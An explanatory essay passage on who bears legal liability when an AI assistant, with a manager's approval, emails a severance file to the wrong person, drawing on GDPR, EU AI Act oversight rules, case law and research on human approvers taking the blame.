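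Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* explains that most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For the personnel files, the controller is the company. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, reached the same conclusion about AI assistants in guidance it published on 18 February 2026. According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, a service that processes personal data to run an assistant will typically be a processor, acting on the controller's behalf.

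The company can't avoid paying compensation just by showing that the manager pressed "Send". In *juris* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller doesn't escape liability merely because someone acting under its authority made the mistake. The employee must still prove harm, however. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), shop staff mistakenly handed a customer's contract papers to another customer and got them back within about half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical fear of misuse isn't compensable damage if the recipient never learned what the papers contained. Getting a file deleted before anyone reads it can therefore reduce both the harm to the employee and the compensation the company owes.

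Electronic commerce law treats automated systems similarly. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody saw the terms, and the official comments treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it. The Act covers transactions, so it helps to attribute the email to the company but doesn't determine what the company owes the employee.

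The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the airline then refused to pay it. Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than a leaked file.

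California has since made the rule explicit in AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law sets no rule for dividing blame between developers and users, and a developer can still argue that its product didn't cause the harm or that the user was at fault.

The provider of the assistant is harder to hold liable. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a processor is liable only if it breached its own duties or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. A lawyer could argue that the assistant went outside its instructions by emailing the wrong Chen, but the manager's approval would weaken that argument. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But according to its recitals, an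 infringement of privacy doesn't by itself create liability. The company's best claim against the provider is therefore probably under their contract, which may limit what the company can recover.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

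Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A manager who has forty prompts to clear in a morning and no way to change a recipient would be poorly placed to provide that oversight.

These duties probably don't cover the severance email. The Act lists systems intended for decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, so an assistant that helped decide whom to dismiss could qualify, but one that only sends an agreement people have already negotiated generally wouldn't.

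An amendment that the Council adopted on 29 June 2026 also delayed the duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Singapore's guidance is closer to the manager's situation, though it is voluntary. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations define when a person must approve an action, and lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set. Emailing a severance agreement to an office supplier would fall under at least the first three.

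### When the approver takes the blame

The courts may hold the company liable, but its own investigation could still blame the manager, because the log shows her name beside the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in her position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, a person with limited control may take the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

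One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where investigators put much of the blame on the operators. A control-room light showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The poor prompt shown earlier misleads in a similar way, because it repeats the manager's instruction instead of showing the file's actual destination.

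In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift responsibility onto the people overseeing them. Green would require institutions to justify using the system at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then review both.

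If the manager catches 17% of wrong sends, as in the earlier figures, 83 of every 100 would go out with her approval on record. An investigator who looked only at those 83 records would conclude each time that the manager had been careless, even though the company could have predicted that she would miss most wrong sends.

A defender of approval gates can reply that Green studied government algorithms, such as those that help decide benefits or bail, where the overseer often knows no more than the system does. But the manager knows which Chen she meant, and removing her approval would remove one of the few chances to use that knowledge. The flight-simulation experiment also found that people can check a decision more carefully when they expect to answer for it.

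This reply is convincing only if she had a real chance to catch the mistake. If the screen showed "supplier" directly above "our outside lawyer" and she had few other prompts that day, it is fair to hold her partly responsible. If it showed only a name, or if she had no time to read it, whoever designed the process is mostly responsible. The company can find out which is closer to the truth by planting the test emails suggested earlier and measuring how many its managers catch. It should do this before relying on their approvals, and certainly before disciplining anyone for a mistaken one.
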